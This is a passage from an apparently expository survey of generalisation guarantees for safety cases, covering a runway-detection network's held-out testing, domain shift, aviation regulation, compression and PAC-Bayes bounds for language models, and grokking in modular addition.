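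There are at least two ways around this result. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the trained model with a simpler surrogate that behaves similarly, and applies uniform convergence to the surrogate. In the linear example, the surrogate could be a model without the noise weights. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) requires sample and true error to agree only for models that fit the sample perfectly, and shows that this weaker condition can explain good generalisation in a linear regression problem. In the example above, the condition excludes the model that caused the problem, because that model gets the mirrored sample wrong.

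The example also matters less for safety than it may seem, because the sample error there is higher than the true error. A safety case needs protection against the reverse, where the true error is higher. However, the usual proofs bound the difference in both directions at once, so this asymmetry does not improve their bounds.

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about the classical bounds. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed using generalisation bounds to calculate how often a system causes a hazard, but expected only black-box approaches to be usable for deep networks in the near future. *MLEAP*, a 2024 study for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, lists misunderstanding of generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls. Some measures based on weight size correlate negatively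 with generalisation, so an engineer who relied on one could choose the worse network.

### What a white-box bound would add

A white-box bound would compute $\varepsilon$ from the trained weights and the training data. Developers could then train on all their labelled images. They could also retrain the network and recompute $\varepsilon$ without collecting a new test set, whereas a held-out set becomes less trustworthy each time its results influence the next version. Above all, such a bound could explain why the error rate is low, which a held-out test cannot do.

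Balduzzi and colleagues compare bounds from held-out data to testing ordinary software, and complexity-based bounds to analysing its code. They recommend using a large held-out set to get a tight bound and using complexity-based bounds to look for signs of overfitting, because the latter were still loose. For an image classifier with a measured accuracy of 65%, a bound based on compressing the network guaranteed just over 5%. For lack of time, they applied only the held-out method to their runway network.

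Their calculation estimates the mean and spread of the network's errors, each divided by the uncertainty the network reported for it. It assumes a million test images, more than they had collected, and treats the errors observed on a smaller set as if they came from the million. For the horizontal position of the point where the runway's edges would meet, the observed mean of these divided errors was 0.284. Given a million images, the true mean would lie between 0.255 and 0.313 with very high confidence.

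Balduzzi and colleagues present this as an optimistic example. One of its assumptions is that the errors are normally distributed, but the data departed from that distribution mainly in the extremes, which matter most for a landing. Under a normal distribution, an error more than six standard deviations from the mean occurs about twice in a billion images. Without that assumption, the mean and standard deviation guarantee only that it occurs in at most 1 image in 36.

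They also left out one runway, saying it would have skewed their later analysis of the filter. Its errors were clearly biased, probably because the network was trained on too little similar data. But a guarantee for unfamiliar runways has to allow for such cases, so leaving this one out makes the network look better than it is.

### A million frames are not a million images

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the images are independent, and frames from a video are not. If a shadow causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause an error in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flight at six frames a second or nine hours at thirty, but they note that the images recorded at the faster rate would be less diverse.

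The loss can be estimated from the correlation $\rho_k$ between errors that are $k$ frames apart. For a long recording, the average error varies about as much as it would with only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}$$

independent images. Suppose that the correlation fades exponentially, falling to about 37% after five seconds, or 30 frames. The denominator is then about 60, and a million frames are worth roughly 16,700 independent images. That is fewer than the 26,500 needed for an error rate within 0.01. Recording at thirty frames a second would yield five times as many frames per hour and almost no additional information.

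Errors specific to one runway do not fade at all. If the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway at one airport, it may do so on every approach there. For a claim about runways the network has never encountered, the independent unit is therefore the runway. Suppose that developers choose 50 runways at random and measure the error rate on each. For the average of these rates, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(200)/100} \approx 0.23$ at 99% confidence. The measured average could be off by up to 23 percentage points, however many frames the developers recorded at each runway. This bound is loose if the rates barely differ between runways, but the biased runway that Balduzzi and colleagues excluded suggests that they can differ considerably.

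### When the conditions change

So far, the test images have come from the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound for the case where they do not. Let $R_S$ be a network's error rate in the old conditions, where the test images were taken, and $R_T$ its error rate in the new conditions, where the aircraft will fly. Let $D$ be the largest difference, over all pairs of networks $h$ and $h'$ of the same architecture, between how often the two disagree in the old conditions and how often they disagree in the new ones. Let $h^*$ be the network with the lowest combined error, $\lambda = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$.

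If $h$ is wrong in the new conditions, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_T(h^*) + \Pr_T[h \ne h^*] \;\le\; R_T(h^*) + \Pr_S[h \ne h^*] + D.$$

In the old conditions, the two can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_S[h \ne h^*] \le R_S(h) + R_S(h^*)$. Substituting this gives

$$R_T(h) \;\le\; R_S(h) + D + \lambda.$$

Developers can measure $R_S$ on labelled images from the old conditions. In principle, they can estimate $D$ from unlabelled images of both the old and new conditions, because checking whether two networks disagree requires no correct answers. For a large architecture, the VC problem arises again, because some pair of networks will agree on nearly all the old images and disagree on nearly all the new ones. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the new conditions.

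For example, suppose a network must classify a runway as nearer or farther than one kilometre. In the old region, every runway is 30 metres wide. In the new region, every runway is twice as wide and twice as long, and aircraft begin their approaches twice as far away. The pictures can then look the same in both regions, which makes $D$ zero. But a runway 1.5 kilometres away in the new region looks like one 750 metres away in the old region, and no network can classify both correctly from the picture alone. This makes $\lambda$ large, which cannot be detected from unlabelled pictures. Daedalean's second network avoids this problem because it estimates only the runway's shape in the picture and the true dimensions come from a database. The safety argument therefore depends on the database too, as the second test flight showed.

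### Operating conditions and monitors

Developers can partly address the problem of changed conditions by restricting the operational design domain. The landing system's domain includes only daylight, clear weather and hard-surface runways. The statistical claim then covers only flights in those conditions, which the test images have to represent.

Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of permitted aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes to check how well their images covered it. About 700 boxes contained at least one image. Many of the empty boxes correspond to approaches that are dangerous to fly, such as a steep descent far to one side of the runway. The team also needed more images of bad weather, deserts and runways wider than 50 metres.

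A data set with images in every box is not necessarily representative. For an average-case guarantee, the images should occur in the same proportions as in use, so most should come from ordinary approaches. If a team adds many dangerous approaches, it learns more about them, but its overall error rate no longer describes normal flying unless it reweights the results. If it keeps the natural proportions, rare approaches affect the average so little that the network could fail on all of them and still have a very low error rate. Measuring the error rate separately for each condition avoids this conflict, but requires a sample for each one.

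Galibert and colleagues found more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. They still considered the methods useful and recommended using the operational design domain to plan data collection and the trained network's behaviour to find what was missing.

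A monitor can check during flight whether an image resembles the training data. Daedalean's monitor scores each image and rejects it if the score is too high. The team tested it on runway images and on pictures that the first network had wrongly identified as runways. At the chosen threshold, the monitor accepted 96.4% of the genuine runway images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were genuine. The genuine images it rejected showed runways that were very close, very distant or hard to see.

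These figures depend on the unusual images in the test, which all came from one source. Images from a camera with a cracked lens, or of an airport covered in volcanic ash, might get quite different scores. Developers cannot draw a representative sample of everything outside the operating conditions, so they have no general error rate for the monitor. The monitor would also accept the pictures of double-sized runways in the example above, because they look exactly like the training data.

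### Using the error rate in a safety case

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) connects these ideas to a conventional safety case. It defines generalisation error as the probability that the network misclassifies an input, when inputs occur with the same frequencies as in use. This is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand, which the safety standard IEC 61508 uses for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. A bound on generalisation error therefore also bounds the probability of failure on demand.

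A classifier's error has three parts. Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could achieve, and is above zero when the correct label is uncertain. Approximation error is the difference between Bayes error and the error of the best network with the chosen architecture. Estimation error is the difference between that best network's error and the trained network's error. Suppose that a runway detector is wrong on 3% of images, and that the best network with its architecture would be wrong on 1%. If any classifier would be wrong on at least 0.5% because some images are too blurred to judge, then Bayes error is 0.5%, approximation error is 0.5% and estimation error is 2%.

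Each part of the error corresponds to a stage of development. Data preparation affects Bayes error, the choice of architecture affects approximation error, and training affects estimation error. In practice, nobody knows the error rate of the best possible network, so developers cannot measure the parts separately. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying how most development activities affect the error is an open problem.

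They propose turning evidence from development into a limited prior belief, which operation without failures can then strengthen. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the failure probability is at most $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, and have no opinion about how the remaining 10% is spread. Conservative Bayesian inference then uses whichever prior satisfies that belief and gives the least favourable result. If the system must have a failure probability of at most $p$, with $p \ge \epsilon$, then after $n$ demands without failure the assessor's confidence is at least

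$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n},$$

where $\theta$ is the initial confidence, here 0.9. For $p = 10^{-3}$, 3,000 demands without failure raise the guaranteed confidence to 99.3%. But if the requirement is $10^{-4}$, the same figure as in the prior belief, the formula gives 90% for every $n$. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% just above $10^{-4}$, where no amount of testing can distinguish it from a system that meets the requirement. Analytical evidence for a stricter figure than the one required is therefore very valuable, as Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument about prior beliefs would suggest.

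Zhao and colleagues give formal verification as one possible source of the prior. If a tool proves that the label stays constant in a region around each labelled example, and those regions cover 99.99% of the inputs that occur in use, then the error rate is at most $10^{-4}$, provided that the labels are correct throughout the regions. They illustrate this with inputs along a line, where such coverage is possible, but it is much harder to achieve for images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a region that allows each to change by 8/255 covers about $10^{-3694}$ of all possible images. Real photographs occupy only a small part of that space, but a new photograph is still unlikely to lie that close to a labelled example.

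The method also assumes that demands are independent and that the conditions of use do not change. Zhao and colleagues list both assumptions as open challenges, so their framework organises the evidence from the runway tests but does not solve the problems of correlated frames and new airports.

### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people and systems that work with people under human oversight. EASA states that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The paper sets objectives and describes "anticipated" means of compliance. Research, certification projects and industry standards are to complete these means. EASA and Collins Aerospace have also studied formal methods as a possible part of learning assurance.

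In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested asking how developers verify that a model performs its function "at an appropriate level of performance and meeting generalisation and robustness properties". The question does not set a bound or a confidence level. EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and how much people rely on the system, so a landing aid that a pilot can check would need less evidence than an autonomous one.

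EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

In November 2025, EASA published a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, which is a step towards formal rules. Its stated purpose is to set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation lasted three months. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

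The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, is developing it with the American body SAE as ED-324/ARP6983. In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the process standard by the end of 2022. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples due in June 2027.

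## Generalisation bounds for language models

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound was useless for the runway detector because it gives the same margin to every network of an architecture, including those that have memorised random labels. A useful bound for a large network has to depend on the specific network that training produced. Researchers have computed such bounds for networks that classify handwritten digits and, more recently, for language models with up to 70 billion weights.

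### Networks with short descriptions

A network with a short description has little room to memorise its training data. To turn this into a bound, suppose that before seeing the data, developers choose a code that writes each possible network as a string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. If network $h$ takes $K(h)$ bits, then by Kraft's inequality the values of $2^{-K(h)}$ over all networks sum to at most 1.

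The developers can now divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ unequally. Each network gets the share $\delta\,2^{-K(h)}$, so networks with short descriptions get most of it. For one fixed network, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ that the true error exceeds the measured error by $\varepsilon$ or more. Setting this equal to the network's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all networks at once,

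$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat R$ can be the average loss on the $n$ training examples if the examples are independent and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If the loss instead has range $\Delta$, the square root is multiplied by $\Delta$.

For a network with a description of $K = 1$ million bits (125 kilobytes) and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.19 with 10 million examples and about 0.06 with 100 million. Requiring greater confidence barely widens the margin, because $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only about 3 while $K \ln 2$ is about 693,000.

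The bound also correctly gives no guarantee for a network that memorises random labels. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain, on average, at least $50{,}000 \times \log_2 10 \approx 166{,}000$ bits of information about them. With $n = 50{,}000$, the margin is then at least 1.07, which is above the maximum error rate of 1. True labels follow patterns, so a network that fits them may have a much shorter description.

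Choosing the code in advance is essential. Otherwise someone could wait until training had finished and give the resulting network a one-bit name.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to a whole probability distribution over networks. The *prior* $P$ is a distribution over weight settings that developers fix before seeing the data. The *posterior* $Q$ is one they choose afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but $P$ need not be anyone's belief and $Q$ need not follow from Bayes' rule. In a common form, the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

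$$R(Q) \;\le\; \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

$R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are the true and measured errors, averaged over networks drawn from $Q$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $Q$, where $q$ and $p$ are the densities of $Q$ and $P$. It measures how much the posterior $Q$ differs from the prior $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single network that has probability $2^{-K}$ under $P$, the divergence is $K \ln 2$, and the result is almost the description-length bound.

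Suppose that the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that training moves the weight to 1. If the network works only when this weight is accurate to about a thousandth, $Q$ must have a standard deviation of about 0.001, and the divergence is 6.9. If the network works equally well when $Q$ has a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 0.5. Over a million independent weights, the totals are 6.9 million and 0.5 million. Networks that still work when their weights are disturbed therefore get better bounds.

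Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this to classifiers with millions of weights, trained on tens of thousands of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. They sorted the digits into two classes and trained each network normally. They then adjusted the mean and spread of every weight in $Q$ to make the bound as small as possible. The bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, compared with an error rate of 50% for random guessing. Bounds computed from held-out images were about 3%.

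The images were independent and the loss was the ordinary error rate, but the guarantee covers a *randomised* network, which draws new weights from $Q$ for every prediction, whereas a product would normally have fixed weights. If the average error over $Q$ is at most 16%, a single network drawn from $Q$ could still have up to a 50% chance of an error rate above 32%. The theorem does not cover the original trained network.

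### Documents as examples

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss on each token is usually $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The loss is 1 bit if $p$ is one half and about 10 bits if $p$ is one thousandth. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Assigning them all equal probability gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any higher bound on the loss is vacuous.

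This loss violates two conditions of the description-length bound. Tokens depend on the text before them, and the loss is unbounded because $p$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, handled the dependence by treating each document as one example and averaging the loss over its tokens. Tokens within a document can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the documents are sampled independently.

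They limited the loss by smoothing the model's predictions. The smoothed model gives each token the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the loss can never exceed about 20 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.07 bits to any token's loss. However, the guarantee now covers the smoothed model. If someone used that model to write text, about one token in twenty would be a random choice from the whole vocabulary.

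The remaining difficulty was the model's size. Lotfi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 124 million weights, from scratch. They used a random seed to generate the starting weights and a fixed projection, then trained only a shorter list of numbers, which the projection turned into changes to the weights. The description therefore needed little more than that list.

This gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token, the first non-vacuous one for a language model. The compressed model's measured loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The same architecture trained normally had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound of 70.76 bits was vacuous, so only the worse model had an informative bound. Four larger compressed models, with up to 849 million weights, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues concluded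 that larger models find simpler descriptions of the data, although the bounds improved only slightly.

### Tokens as examples

A collection of text contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses this larger count without assuming that tokens are independent. It compares each token's actual loss with the loss expected given the preceding text. The difference has an expected value of zero whatever text came before, though its distribution can depend on that text. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums of such differences, so $n$ becomes the number of tokens rather than documents.

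With billions or trillions of examples, much milder compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues took models that others had trained in the usual way and used quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. The smallest GPT-2 got a bound of 7.61 bits on 9 billion tokens. For Meta's LLaMA 2 models, rounded to about 2 bits per weight, the bounds on 1.2 trillion tokens were 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 6.39 bits for the one with 70 billion. Random guessing would give 14.97 bits.

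The larger model has the worse bound because its description is ten times as long. At 2 bits per weight, the smaller model takes about 14 billion bits, and the formula gives a margin of 6 percentage points for an error rate. The larger model takes about 140 billion bits, which gives a margin of 20 points. Lotfi and colleagues bounded how often the model's top choice for the next token is wrong at 47.5% for the smaller model and 58.3% for the larger.

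However, this method bounds a different quantity, the gap between a model's performance on the training text and its performance if every context were kept and a new next token were drawn for each. It does not cover new contexts. If only one token could ever follow each context, drawing again would return the same tokens, so the gap would be zero even for a model that had memorised the training text and could not handle a new sentence.

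Real text is much less predictable than that. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA 2 as a stand-in for the true distribution and found that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens. For GPT-2 models, they also estimated the quantity that they bound, and it correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only four sizes of one model.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same quantity for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. They used a sharper inequality that takes into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let $C$ be the length of the model's description per training token, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The largest term in the 2024 bound grows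 with $\sqrt{C}$, while in the new one it grows with $C$, which is much smaller when $C$ is small. The gap between the smoothed, quantised model's expected loss and the original model's training loss is at most

$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + (\text{loss added by quantisation}),$$

where $\Sigma$ measures the variation of the loss. For typical values, with 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues calculate $1.22 + 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.10 \approx 1.8$ nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guarantee is about 3.8 nats per token, compared with about 11 for random guessing.

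They evaluated the bound at 4 bits per weight on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not quantise properly. For the rest, the bound improved with size because $\Sigma$ and the loss from quantisation both fell. But the first and third terms make up most of the gap, and they do not shrink as long as the bits per weight and the ratio of weights to tokens stay the same.

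Finzi and colleagues therefore estimated how much information a model had absorbed from the data by adding up how far the loss at each point in training exceeded the final loss. This estimate grows more slowly than the data set, so the resulting generalisation gap shrinks with scale. The method gives worse bounds than quantisation for the models they tested, and they predict it will give better ones only at 20 to 30 billion weights. It also relies on an estimate of how far the data can be compressed once the model is known, so its guarantee is weaker than the one based on counting bits.

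The guarantees cover different things:

| Work | Network covered | Examples | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Randomised | Independent images | 16–22% error | 50% error |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Compressed and smoothed, 124 million weights | Independent documents | 12.12 bits per token | 15.62 bits |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | Quantised and smoothed, 7 billion weights | Tokens in training contexts | 4.28 bits per token | 14.97 bits |
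| Finzi and colleagues, typical values | Quantised and smoothed | Tokens in training contexts | About 5.5 bits per token | About 15.6 bits |

### Newer bounds

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of features a model uses internally, which is in the tens of thousands, rather than by the number of weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bounds are 14.84 bits for the smallest GPT-2 and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for random guessing. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11, which is vacuous. These bounds are looser than the 2024 ones but need far less data.

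Another method is to apply a theorem to a simpler surrogate network. If the theorem limits the surrogate's error to 20%, and the surrogate and the original network disagree on at most 3% of inputs, then the original's error is at most 23%. Developers can estimate the disagreement from unlabelled inputs. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops bounds from certifiable surrogates, which could help extend guarantees from compressed models to the models people use.

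Bounds can also cover smaller changes to a model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the case where developers keep the weights fixed and search for a good prompt, the instruction placed before the user's text. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits if all tokens are equally likely. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin on the error rate is 0.33. If the prior favours sensible English and the chosen prompt takes only 60 bits, the margin falls to 0.15. The bound can apply to the error rate on the actual task, which is more useful in a safety case than the loss on the next token. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers another kind of task-focused training, which rewards a model for answers that can be checked automatically.

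### The case for a held-out set

Developers who only want a number don't need any of this. The normally trained GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits on held-out text. If that text consisted of 100,000 independent documents, Hoeffding's inequality with $\alpha = 0.05$ would guarantee a loss of at most about 4.5 bits at 95% confidence, whereas the bound from the training data was 70.76. The guarantee would cover the smoothed model without any compression, and it would apply to new contexts as well as old ones.

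*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for published results on images and tabular data. The original researchers had used part of the training data to choose a good prior and the rest to compute the bound. The paper calculates what they could have guaranteed by stopping training after the first part and using the rest as a test set. The test set gave the tighter guarantee in 13 of 14 cases. For one digit classifier, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 1.20%, compared with 1.55% from PAC-Bayes. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) still describes the best bounds as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

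Defenders of the bounds can reply that the bounds help to explain why learning worked, and experiments by Lotfi and colleagues give this some support. In their 2023 work, shuffling the tokens in each training sequence made the bounds worse, as expected if the models were using word order. In their 2024 work, a version of GPT-2 limited to the last two tokens had a bound of 9.0 bits, compared with 7.6 for one that could use up to 1,024, which suggests that the better bound reflects longer patterns. As a model's weights were rounded more coarsely, its recall of random number sequences also fell much faster than its recall of sequences with a pattern. These results fit the view that language models generalise because text has structure that they can store compactly.

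Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes explains generalisation. They prove that, for most such bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how well networks drawn from the prior fit the training data. To guarantee an error rate of 1.5% from 60,000 digits with one standard bound, the prior must give a probability of at least $5.3 \times 10^{-12}$ to networks with a training error of at most 1.65%. Even a prior that sorts the digits perfectly into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and then labels each cluster at random falls short, because its chance of getting every label right is only $10^{-20}$. The prior must therefore favour good networks before the data are used, and the theorem does not explain why it should. A tighter bound would require less of the prior but would still depend on it.

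Compression bounds explain generalisation by the observation that good networks have short descriptions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why training finds such networks. A good PAC-Bayes bound also does not always exist. Nagarajan and Kolter extended their argument to a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with fixed weights, which stays close to 1 in their example although the true error is tiny.

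A held-out set gives a better number for a safety case than a bound computed from training data. The bound does have one practical advantage for language models, because it doesn't need held-out text. Such text is a fair test only if the model has never seen it, which is hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web.

### Average loss and harm

Suppose two medical chatbots differ only when they state a dose. At the token that decides between a safe dose and a lethal one, the first gives the safe dose a probability of 0.999 and the second gives it 0.9. Over a million such questions, the first would give about 1,000 lethal doses and the second about 100,000. Their losses on that token are 0.0014 and 0.152 bits. If one token in 100,000 is of this kind, their average losses differ by 0.0000015 bits. Finzi and colleagues' typical gap of 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, is more than a million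 times larger than that difference.

Tighter bounds would not solve this. A bound might guarantee that a model's average loss is within 0.01 bits per token of what it would be without dangerous mistakes. If each mistake adds at most 20 bits, the guarantee still allows one mistake in every 2,000 tokens. If answers are 500 tokens long and contain at most one mistake each, a quarter of them could be dangerous.

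The loss also measures how well a model predicts text, not how safe its answers are. A model that accurately predicts a web page of dangerous advice has a low loss on that page. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) found that the chat versions of LLaMA 2 had worse bounds than the originals, and attributed this to the effect of dialogue training on next-token prediction. A developer could therefore make a model's answers safer while making its bound worse. Finzi and colleagues themselves suggest that the quality of the text a model generates may matter more than its loss on natural text.

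Suppose instead that experts could label every answer as harmful or harmless, and that a model gave no harmful answers to $n$ independent training questions. A fixed model with harm rate $p$ would achieve this with probability at most $e^{-pn}$. Giving each model its share of $\delta$ as before yields

$$p \;\le\; \frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For a model with a description of 14 billion bits, showing that $p$ is at most one in a million would take about $10^{16}$ labelled answers. By the 3/n rule, a held-out set would need only 3 million. If developers had fixed the model before collecting the questions and used the questions only to choose a 312-bit prompt, they would need about 220 million. Even 3 million answers is a lot for experts to label, which is one reason to look for ways to estimate rare failures from the weights.

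## Predicting what a network learns about modular addition

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds networks with short descriptions. Researchers have studied this question on addition modulo a prime $p$, a task small enough to analyse completely. The network must add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$. Clocks work similarly, since five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. On this task, a network can answer every training example correctly for thousands of steps while getting most other sums wrong, and then learn to get those right too. Power and colleagues reported this behaviour, known as *grokking*, in 2022.

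### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used $p = 113$ and trained a one-layer transformer on about 3,830 of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs of numbers, or 30%. More than $10^{18{,}000}$ tables of answers agree with those training pairs, and only one is addition modulo 113. Each number enters the network as a list of 113 values, all zero except for a single 1, so before training nothing in the network marks 5 as next to 6. Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100%.

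Anyone can check the finished network on all 12,769 pairs, so a safety case for it would not need a theory of generalisation. The task is useful because researchers can compare a theory of learning with a result they know completely.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the weights compute, which the York researchers would have called decompositional analysis. The network places each number on a circle as an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes $\cos(2\pi k a/113)$ and $\sin(2\pi k a/113)$. Identities such as

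$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

then give the cosine and sine of the angle for $a+b$. The score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a weighted sum of

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}.$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A single frequency would barely distinguish that answer from some others. With $k = 14$, an answer 8 too low gets a cosine of 0.998, because $14 \times 8$ is one less than 113. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the cosines add up to about 1.4 for the same wrong answer and 5 for the right one.

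This formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula, the test loss fell to a fifth of its previous value. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing the other frequencies did not increase it.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could follow its growth during training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric algorithm formed gradually while test accuracy hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. The cause seems to be weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once both methods fit the training data, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

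These are all explanations after the fact. Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by inspecting networks that had already learned it, and they acknowledge that they could not have predicted when test accuracy would jump.

### Deriving the frequencies from the training objective

The weight-decay explanation suggests that, in general, training tends towards the solution that separates right answers from wrong ones most clearly for a given size of weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the trigonometric functions from this principle.

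A network's *margin* on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Its margin on a data set is the smallest of these. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so margins should be compared between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Suppose two such networks have margins of 0.2 and 0.1, and scaling up their weights multiplies every score by 100. The margins become 20 and 10, and the losses are roughly $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-10}$, or $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$. As the penalty on large weights gets weaker, the weights that minimise the loss plus the penalty grow, and minimisation favours the solution with the larger margin. This is an example of *implicit bias*, a learning rule's tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others.

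Morwani and colleagues' theorem describes every network with the largest possible margin. It applies to training under these conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer of at least $4(p-1)$ units, or 448 for $p = 113$. Each unit squares its input, and there are no constant terms.
- The training data contain all $p^2$ pairs.
- The size of the weights is the $L_{2,3}$ norm, which takes the ordinary length of each unit's list of weights, cubes these lengths, adds them up and takes the cube root.
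- The penalty on that size is vanishingly small, and training reaches the lowest possible value of the loss plus the penalty.

Write $u(a)$ and $v(b)$ for a unit's weights on the two inputs and $w(c)$ for its weights on the outputs. The theorem states that in each active unit all three are cosines of the same frequency, with matching phases, and that each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies appears in at least one unit. The largest margin is exactly

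$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}\,(p-1)}.$$

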